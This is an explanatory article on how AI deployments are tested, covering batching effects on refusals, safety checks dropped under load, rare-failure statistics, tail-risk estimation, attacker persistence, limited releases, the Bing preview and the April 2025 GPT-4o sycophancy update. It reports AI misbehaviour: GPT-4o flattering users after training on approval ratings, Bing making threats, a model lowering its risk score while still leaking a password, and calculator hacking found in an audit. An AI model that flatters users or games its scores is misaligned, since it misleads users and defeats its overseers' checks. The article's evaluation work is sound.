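*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined whether batching can turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. One experiment used 55 cases in which the label given to a reply had appeared to change with the batch. The change recurred in 22 of them on the standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and in none with a setting that makes the calculations independent of the batch. These cases were chosen because they looked unstable, so the result does not indicate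 how often ordinary refusals change.

Across 15 models, Kadadekar found no general tendency for batching to disturb safety answers more than other answers. The mix of requests in a batch also had no detectable overall effect, although the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Batching therefore seems to make some individual refusals unreliable without making models less safe on average. This matters most for requests where even one harmful answer is unacceptable. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals at the batch setting used in production.

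Heavy traffic can do more damage to the filters around a model. AI in Testing Daily's *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026) summarises load tests from Project Iris, a safety project that Reflection AI and the SGLang team published on 30 November 2026. With 64 simultaneous users, the server dropped 18.38% of safety checks because of its standard way of freeing memory. With protected memory, it produced 59.95 million tokens (pieces of text) over six hours without missing a check.

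Suppose a filter catches 95 of every 100 harmful replies on a quiet staging server. If the production server drops 18.38% of checks at random and lets the unchecked replies through, the filter catches only about 78. The number of harmful replies that reach users rises from 5 to about 22, more than four times as many, even though the model produces no more harmful replies and the filter is just as accurate on the replies it checks.

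If the system blocks every reply that has no completed check, no extra harmful replies get through, but 18.38% of ordinary replies fail too. A company under pressure to keep its service running might be tempted to switch that rule off. The figure applies to one server setup and one level of traffic, so other developers need to measure their own systems. AI in Testing Daily advises them to confirm that an application stops safely when a check times out or returns no score.

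### What has to match

These cases give a fairly concrete list of what a staging build has to copy.

| Part of the build | Failure behind it | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and any text that other code adds | Claude Code's length limit, Grok's outdated instructions | The complete text that reaches the model in production |
| Reasoning effort | Claude Code's lower default | The setting that most users have |
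| Conversation memory | Claude Code's discarded reasoning | Sessions that someone leaves for over an hour and resumes |
| Experiments and new features | The two experiments that hid the Claude Code bug | The same features on and off as for customers |
| Routing and server configuration | Sonnet 4's misdirected requests, Cloudflare's exposed cache | The same route and server settings as customers' requests |
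| Chips and compiler | Foreign characters and missing words on Anthropic's TPU servers | Every type of hardware in use, with debugging tools off |
| Batching | Kadadekar's unstable refusals | Production batch settings |
| Safety filters | Project Iris's dropped checks | Peak traffic and a count of missing checks |

Developers can check the first two rows automatically by recording the text and settings that reach the model in production and comparing them with those in staging. This would have revealed Grok's extra instructions immediately if xAI had done it after the update. It would have missed the compiler bug, because the input was correct and the error was in the calculation. To find that kind of error, developers need to put the same questions to both systems many times and compare the replies.

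Conversation memory and load are harder to match because they depend on what users do. A server that is eight hours into sessions with a thousand people can behave differently from one that has just started, even if their settings are identical.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025), which applies to AI systems in government agencies, addresses part of this list. It recommends that agencies ensure staging "mirrors the production environment in configurations, libraries, and dependencies", as far as suits the use. Because this is not a requirement, an agency can comply without a matching staging environment. The standard does require agencies to verify that the system is ready and to release it in phases.

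The recommendation covers system prompts, settings and server software, if an agency interprets "configurations" broadly. It doesn't mention the age of a session or the level of traffic. Agencies must test computational performance, and the explanatory notes suggest measuring response times and resource use under various loads. But a server that skips safety checks may respond faster than one that completes them, and so could do well on these measures. Agencies must also test their safety measures by deliberately causing faults, which is more relevant to the Project Iris failure. An agency could meet this requirement by making the filter time out and checking whether the reply still gets through.

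The standard also applies to systems that agencies buy. An agency can copy its own prompts and software into staging, but it usually can't copy the supplier's servers or find out which of them handled a request. The notes advise agencies to understand automatic model updates and any option to disable them. A fixed model version would not have prevented the failures in the table, because none came from a change to the model. The requirement to test periodically after deployment is more useful here, because those tests run on whatever build the supplier is providing at the time.

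## Rare failures and the number of test runs

Even a test in a perfect copy of production would miss failures too rare to appear in its sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a million test conversations include at least one such failure is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 10%. A billion real conversations would contain about 100. The developer would therefore most likely see no failures in testing, release the system and learn of the problem from its users.

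### What a clean result rules out

If a system fails at rate p and the test runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a clean result would have less than a 5% chance of happening. The approximation is very close. The rule gives 3,000 as the number of clean trials needed to bound a rate below 1 in 1,000, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) puts the exact number at about 2,995.

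| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the rate | Failures this allows in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | about 1 in 170 | nearly 6 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1 million | about 1 in 330,000 | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

Medicine has the same problem, since a treatment can have side effects that no patient in its trial experienced. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning that zero events do not mean zero risk to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

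A clean result is still good evidence about common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares how likely a clean result is for a risky model and for one that fails half as often. On 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test set, a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 0.5% chance of passing them all, and a model that fails 0.5% of the time has about a 7% chance. The safer model is therefore about 14 times as likely to produce a clean result. At failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are 59% and 77%, so a clean result barely distinguishes the models.

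The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and that the grader catches every failure. A tester who runs 100 prompts 30 times each has 3,000 runs but only 100 situations, so the bound of 1 in 1,000 applies to those prompts alone. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles. Even a grader that wrongly flags only 1 reply in 100,000 will produce about ten false alarms in a million replies, so someone has to read the flagged replies to find out whether any are real failures.

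### OpenAI's threshold for new misbehaviour

An audit for unknown kinds of misbehaviour needs more than one sighting, because one odd reply among hundreds of thousands is easy to overlook. For their search of GPT-5.4's production traffic, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. They also assumed that there were at most ten new kinds, and they accepted a 5% chance of missing any kind at or above the threshold. Dividing the 5% among ten kinds leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold θ is the rate that satisfies

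P(fewer than 10 sightings in 700,000 replies at rate θ) = 0.005

The threshold is about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000 replies, a rate at which 20 sightings are expected. The rule of three uses only three expected sightings. Requiring ten actual sightings raises that number to about 16, and allowing for ten kinds of misbehaviour raises it to 20. A misbehaviour just below the threshold could occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies, so "nothing new above the threshold" is a fairly modest claim.

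The assumption about the audit is the weakest part of the calculation. Williams and colleagues' only evidence for it is that the audit found calculator hacking, which was relatively common. If a behavior had to appear 50 times for the audit to detect it, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 10,000.

The threshold is also worse before release, when it would be most useful. With the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 prefixes, the same calculation gives 1 in 10,000, even if the audit needs to see the behaviour only ten times. An inaccurate environment can also hide a behaviour that is common enough to find. The simulation of GPT-5.4 showed calculator hacking in only three or four of 200,000 replies, compared with about 70 at the production rate. If the behaviour had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the audit could easily have missed it.

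### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone prompts

Two prompts that have both produced only safe replies may differ in how close they come to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly drawn reply to a given prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. They use the most failure-prone test prompts to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment:

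1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The theory shows that the upper tails of many distributions take similar shapes. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, so one prompt in 10,000 should exceed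 about 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 should exceed about 1 in 60. A developer could forecast a serious weakness this way without having seen any harmful replies.

The chance of at least one failure, when the model answers each of n prompts once, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if every single p is small.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst among up to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4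 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out all other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers drew at least 100 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

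Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got much worse results with prompts from real people. They took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that the method needs the tail to stay straight and the test set to include the kinds of prompt that produce the worst results in deployment. If a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test set, the fitted line reflects only milder kinds.

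This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In Jones and colleagues' misuse tests, one model wrote all the prompts for a substance from the same instruction, so the test and deployment prompts were very similar. Real users' prompts are more varied, so Schwarzer and Niekum's result is the better guide to production. However, their models had at most 32 billion parameters, and they measured only the first word of each reply.

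Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model until its worst scores fit the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They caution that a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. A developer who trains a model this way therefore needs a separate check.

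The length of the extrapolation matters too. Going from a million test conversations to a billion real ones is a thousandfold increase, about the largest that Jones and colleagues tried. But their largest simulated deployment had 500,000 prompts, and it is unknown whether the line stays straight out to a billion.

### Sampling risky cases more heavily

A tester can also make failures more common in the sample and then adjust the estimated rate to account for this. Williams and colleagues propose this for future versions of deployment simulation. Suppose all the once-in-10-million failures occur in conversations about medication doses, which make up 0.1% of traffic. The failure rate in those conversations is 1 in 10,000, so a million test conversations about medication doses should contain about 100 failures. Multiplying the measured rate by 0.1% gives the overall rate of 1 in 10 million.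 But if half of the failures occur in other conversations, the estimate will be half the true rate, and the tester will not be able to detect the error from the test data.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same idea to replies instead of conversations. They keep the user's request fixed and draw replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. The estimate for a request is

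(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of replies, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge model finds reply xᵢ harmful and 0 if it doesn't. The original model writes that reply with probability p(xᵢ), and the unsafe version writes it with probability q(xᵢ). If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful reply, each appearance of that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. Fifty such replies among 500 would give an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

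To make the unsafe versions, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less. They also blend in the original model's word choices or let the original take over after the first few words, which keeps the replies close to what the original might write. They test different settings on a tenth of the requests and choose the version whose harmful replies best match the original's. They then sample replies from that version for every request and apply the formula.

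Angell and colleagues tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five open models, comparing 1,000 weighted replies per request with 10,000 ordinary ones. The results mostly agreed, and across their tests the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. But the comparison left out requests that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 ordinary ones. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean replies only show that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For one request, they estimate that the model Phi-4 gives a harmful reply 5 times in a trillion, which is too rare to check with any feasible number of ordinary replies.

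Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, had a better reference for comparison, a billion replies from one small model. They tested several ways of producing more examples of rare behaviours, such as swearing or mentioning goblins, and found none that both took little compute and was faithful to the model's real failures. Altering the model's internal activity, as Angell and colleagues do, sometimes produced gibberish and on average did worse than telling the model to misbehave. Less faithful samples also gave less accurate estimates of failure rates. Angell and colleagues mainly studied refusals rather than these behaviours, and the model here had only 0.8 billion parameters, so their method may still work well for harmful requests. A developer who wants to use it for another kind of failure should first check it on a rate that ordinary sampling can measure.

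Outsiders can't use Angell and colleagues' method on closed models, because it requires access to the model's internals. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only prompts and replies. The researchers start with random prompts, keep the fraction with the most severe replies, make variations of those prompts and repeat. If they keep the worst 10% in each of three rounds, and 30% of the prompts that remain produce replies that reach the target severity, the estimated probability of such a reply is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. With as few as 200 prompts, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies.

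This works because length increases gradually, so each round can get closer to the target. But an agent either emails a password file to a stranger or doesn't, so there is nothing to rank until the first failure. The prompts are also strings of words selected by a formula, not messages from users, and Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

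### Attackers, repeated attempts and new abilities

All these estimates assume that people's requests do not depend on where the model is weak, but attackers look for weak spots. Suppose a prompt makes a model fail half the time, and 1 in 5 million ordinary conversations contains it. The prompt then causes 1 failure in 10 million conversations, or about 100 in a billion. If someone posts it online and 10,000 people try it, they will cause about 5,000 more failures.

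When the concern is attackers, it is more useful to measure how much skill and effort a successful attack takes. Testers can hire people to attack the model, but Kaur points out that they can learn little from the attackers' success rate alone. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a model, that failure is about as informative as 4,400 clean prompts in a test meant to tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. If the team breaks 90% of both kinds, its failure is no evidence of which kind it faced. Testers can't infer a failure rate from a successful attack either, because a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in ordinary use, as Jones and colleagues note.

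Even an unskilled attacker can repeat a request, and one that works once in 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of working at least once if sent 1,000 times. Angell and colleagues took the single most likely reply of Llama 3.1 8B to each of their 313 requests and found that 1.6% were harmful. When they drew 10,000 replies to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Rewording a request can also help an attacker. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful replies rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases.

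A rate per reply therefore understates how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed. A misuse test should instead measure success per attacker, allowing as many attempts as the real service does. To do this, the tester also has to copy the service's rate limits and its bans on suspicious accounts.

New abilities cause a different problem, because the old conversations contain no requests that use them. If a candidate model is the first that can make bank transfers, 700,000 replayed conversations may include no transfer requests. The rule of three still gives a bound of about 1 in 230,000, but only for what people asked the old model to do. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sampling can't solve this. A tester can write transfer requests and measure how often the model mishandles them, but can only guess how often and in what circumstances customers will make such requests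 until they have the feature.

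## Limited releases to real users

A company can collect the first real requests to a new feature by releasing it to a few customers before the rest. This is one reason developers often put several steps between staging and full release. Each step shows more directly what will happen in production, but usually puts more people at risk.

### From an unseen run to full release

A limited release can start with a shadow run, in which the production system sends a copy of each live request to the new version but shows users only the old version's reply. Because the new version handles the current mix of requests on production servers, engineers can find server faults that staging hides. The main risk to users is privacy, since a second system processes their messages. As with replayed conversations, nobody reacts to the new version's replies. Engineers also have to simulate an agent's actions,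 because otherwise both versions might charge the same customer.

In opt-in testing, volunteers use a version they know to be unfinished. A failure can harm them because the system's answers and actions are real. Developers learn what people try to do with the new version and how they respond to it over days or weeks. Volunteers can also report problems that no metric covers. But they are often enthusiasts, who may use the product differently from other users.

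A company can instead send a small random share of its traffic to the new version, usually without telling the users. These users are more typical than volunteers, but they have not agreed to take a risk. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a 1% share produces a million test conversations daily, with real consequences that a staging environment cannot reproduce.

An A/B test compares a random group of users who get the new version with another random group who keep the old one over the same period. A difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the new version. Unlike usage records, an A/B test could show whether a new version makes people lonelier than the old one, though it detects only what the company measures.

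In a gradual rollout, the company releases the new version to a growing share of users, for example from 1% to 10% and then to everyone, and rolls back to the old version if something goes wrong. This protects people only if each stage lasts long enough for the harm to appear. A rollback also can't restore a deleted file or undo a decision that someone made on bad advice.

Withdrawing a model can itself upset people. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day when OpenAI decided to retire it in February 2026. Some protested, partly because they found its successor cold.

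### Long conversations in the Bing preview

Microsoft's Bing chatbot is an early example of a limited release that exposed a serious problem. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), experts began in late summer 2022 to try to make the underlying model, GPT-4, misbehave. They then attacked the chatbot itself over many rounds. In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview to people on a waiting list.

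A week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of users had given the AI's answers a thumbs-up. But in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone Microsoft had not intended. It made threatening comments and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft then limited conversations to six turns, intending to raise the limit later.

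The approval figure did not reflect this problem, probably because very long sessions were too rare to affect it. Microsoft found the problem because some people talked to the chatbot for up to two hours and described what happened.

The preview showed Microsoft that people would use a search engine's chatbot for "social entertainment", which the company admits it had not fully envisioned. Microsoft concluded that it could not develop such a product "solely in the lab". The preview supports a narrower conclusion, because a tester could have held a 15-question conversation before release. In the production-rate formula, the preview corrected the shares of situations, and staging could then measure how often the chatbot failed in each.

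Microsoft did something similar. By April, it was using a model to play users in simulated conversations and GPT-4 to label harmful content in them. It was also adding problems found in the preview to its tests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users could easily recognise Bing's threats as a fault, but they are less likely to report a fault they enjoy, such as the flattery in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model.

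OpenAI usually tests many small changes to its training separately and then combines them in one model. This time, the changes were meant to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. (Sycophancy here includes flattery, but also validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.)

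The combined model generally did well on offline evaluations, including those of behaviour. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, OpenAI then A/B tested a handful of candidates with the best scores for intelligence and safety on some users. The winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day.

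The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a specific warning about sycophancy.

Despite its experts' subjective doubts, OpenAI launched a version that had done well in tests, a choice it later called wrong. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after complaints that ChatGPT was praising people excessively, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

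### Why the A/B test did not help

OpenAI had tested HH with real users before the launch, but its metrics measured approval: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use. Someone who enjoys being told that a bad business idea is brilliant may give the reply a thumbs-up and return the next day, so on these measures sycophancy looked like an improvement.

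The A/B test was also a poor independent check, because OpenAI had already used user ratings as a reward in training. A model that had learned to win approval at the expense of honesty would probably do well when OpenAI measured approval again. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. No test in its release process tracked sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

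The number of users was probably not the obstacle, even for rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have had these symptoms without ChatGPT, but an A/B test can show whether a new version makes them more common. Suppose a new version raised the share by half, from p₁ = 0.07% to p₂ = 0.105%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

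n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

users, or 112,000. Two groups of that size would have been less than 0.05% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI would also have needed a reliable way to recognise the signs and a test long enough for them to develop. At the time, it was not searching conversations for psychological distress.

Real users exposed the sycophancy only after the full release. One person asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it "has potential". Sycophancy is easier to recognize in a collection of absurd replies than in a single one, which can pass for ordinary encouragement. The earlier A/B test had added up users' reactions, counting flattered users as satisfied.

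An A/B test also shows only whether the new version is better or worse than the old one, and both may be bad. This weakness undermined the rollback too. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but GG was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

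Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They don't attribute these cases to a single version, so the figure doesn't measure the harm HH did. But it shows why quickly rolling back one update was not enough.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and it published results that August in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of conversations resembling real use, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, a drop of 64%. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users.

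The offline and live results were similar, which suggests that tests before release can predict a change in sycophancy fairly well. The comparison is loose, because the offline test used conversations likely to produce a bad response and its score was not a rate. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the scores for training and testing, it could have missed the same subtle flattery both times, much as approval ratings did with HH.

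An average can also hide where the problem is concentrated. Willison quotes an Anthropic study of people seeking personal guidance from Claude, which found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. If spirituality made up 2% of such conversations, a new version of the model could double the sycophancy rate on that topic while raising the overall rate by less than one percentage point.

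OpenAI had also promised to explain even subtle updates and their known limitations. In October 2025, it published safety results for an update to ChatGPT's default model, including new tests covering emotional reliance. In September 2026, it added detail to its GPT-6 Astra system card about the limits of its alignment tests. Users can now choose between several personalities, which OpenAI had also promised.

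The promises about decisions inside the company are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good, sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" test, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Companies rarely announce versions they decide not to release, so OpenAI could be keeping the first promise without outsiders knowing. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

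There is some reason for doubt. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT shared a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI argues that people return because ChatGPT is useful, which is often true, but users had also returned more often to HH. More evidence may come from an investigation by 42 state attorneys general, who in June 2026 demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

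### Testing with real people under the EU AI Act

European law provides a formal route for some tests with real people. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions (text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026).

Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, in the real world outside the supervised schemes known as regulatory sandboxes. The developer needs an approved plan and, except in some law-enforcement tests, participants' informed consent. Participants can withdraw at any time, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last up to six months and may be extended for another six.

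According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the original rules covered only systems that are high-risk because of their purpose. A 2026 amendment to the Act added Article 60a, which lets member states also allow tests of AI in certain regulated products, such as cars and aircraft. The developer and the authority must agree on a plan, and most of Article 60's safeguards apply, including consent. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and its provisions on real-world testing have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

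The main duties for high-risk systems start later, on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Until December 2027, a company that wants to try a recruitment tool on a few applicants before launch needs an approved plan and the applicants' consent, while a company that launches the tool without a trial does not yet have to meet the Act's main high-risk requirements. Data protection and other laws still apply to both.

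These rules would probably not have covered the GPT-4o test, because a general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system under the Act and ChatGPT was already on the market.

### Field tests by the US standards agency

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests applications with people who know they are taking part. Its programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), has three levels: scripted prompts, red teaming and field testing, in which people use an application much as they normally would. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report on a pilot with seven applications from five organisations.

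Field testers planned a meal or a trip, or asked about a television series whose ending they did not want to know. They chose their own questions, continued until they had what they needed and then filled in a questionnaire. NIST calls these "pseudo-real world conditions" because testers did not have to carry out their plans. The tests follow the rules for human subjects research and require approval from NIST's research protections office.

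NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, based on trained annotators' ratings of the conversations. The averages below use only the five items that annotators scored for both scripted prompts and field tests. The maximum score is 10, and higher scores mean more risk.

| Task | Scripted prompts | Field tests |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Avoiding television spoilers | 2.29 | 2.88 |
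| Planning a meal | 6.30 | 2.84 |

The scripted prompts made the travel application look much safer than the field tests did, and the meal planner much more dangerous. The meal planner probably looked more dangerous because of its script. The eight prompts asked about hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, for someone with nut allergies and for a coeliac patient, and one said "the more raw, the better". Few people planning dinner would make such a series of requests. These scores show that a scripted test can be wrong in either direction, but there were too few scripted prompts, and only one application per task, to tell how large the gap usually is.

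Field testers' ratings implied less risk than the annotators' in two of the three cases. For the meal planner, the testers' answers gave a score of 2.03, while the annotators' labels gave 3.56. The two groups answered different questions, but the gap is another reason not to rely on users' opinions alone. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for similar evaluations.

### Consent and the alternative of exposing everyone

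The objection to unannounced limited releases is that a company makes people take a risk to find out whether its product is safe for others. Even a small share of users can be a lot of people, as 1% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 would have been 5 million. A random sample will include people in a mental health crisis, whom a researcher would normally exclude or protect. Accepting a long set of terms when opening an account is also very different from agreeing to a particular test.

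The usual defence of a limited release is that skipping it exposes everyone at once. Microsoft (2023) said that learning from real-world testing in the Bing preview had been critical to offering the product to more people. Asking users for consent changes the sample, because people who agree may be more confident or more interested in AI than those who refuse. They may also behave differently if they know what the test is about.

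The strength of this defence depends on how likely the test is to detect the harm. Suppose a new version is harmful, and a company gives it to a share s of users before deciding whether to release it to the rest. If the test has a chance d of detecting the harm, the expected share of users who get the harmful version is

s + (1 − s)(1 − d)

If a test on 1% of users has an 80% chance of detecting the harm, expected exposure is about 21%, compared with 100% if the company skips the test. If the test has no chance of detecting the harm (d = 0), expected exposure is 100% with or without it. The HH test was close to this case because the failure improved its metrics.

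A limited release is easier to justify when the company measures the harm it is worried about and has decided in advance what result would stop the release. The company should also have looked for that harm in staging first. GPT-5's offline test suggests that OpenAI could have measured GPT-4o's sycophancy without exposing anyone to it.

A company could ask users once whether they are willing to receive unfinished versions, then exclude children and anyone who declines. The results would be somewhat less accurate, but the company could still randomly split those who agreed into two groups and compare them. For harms that mainly affect the people left out, it would have to rely on other tests.

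Georgetown Law also asks how OpenAI told users, after the rollback, that they had received replies that could reinforce negative emotions or encourage impulsive acts. Telling users after a test ends can't affect its results, and it gives anyone who acted on the model's encouragement a reason to reconsider.
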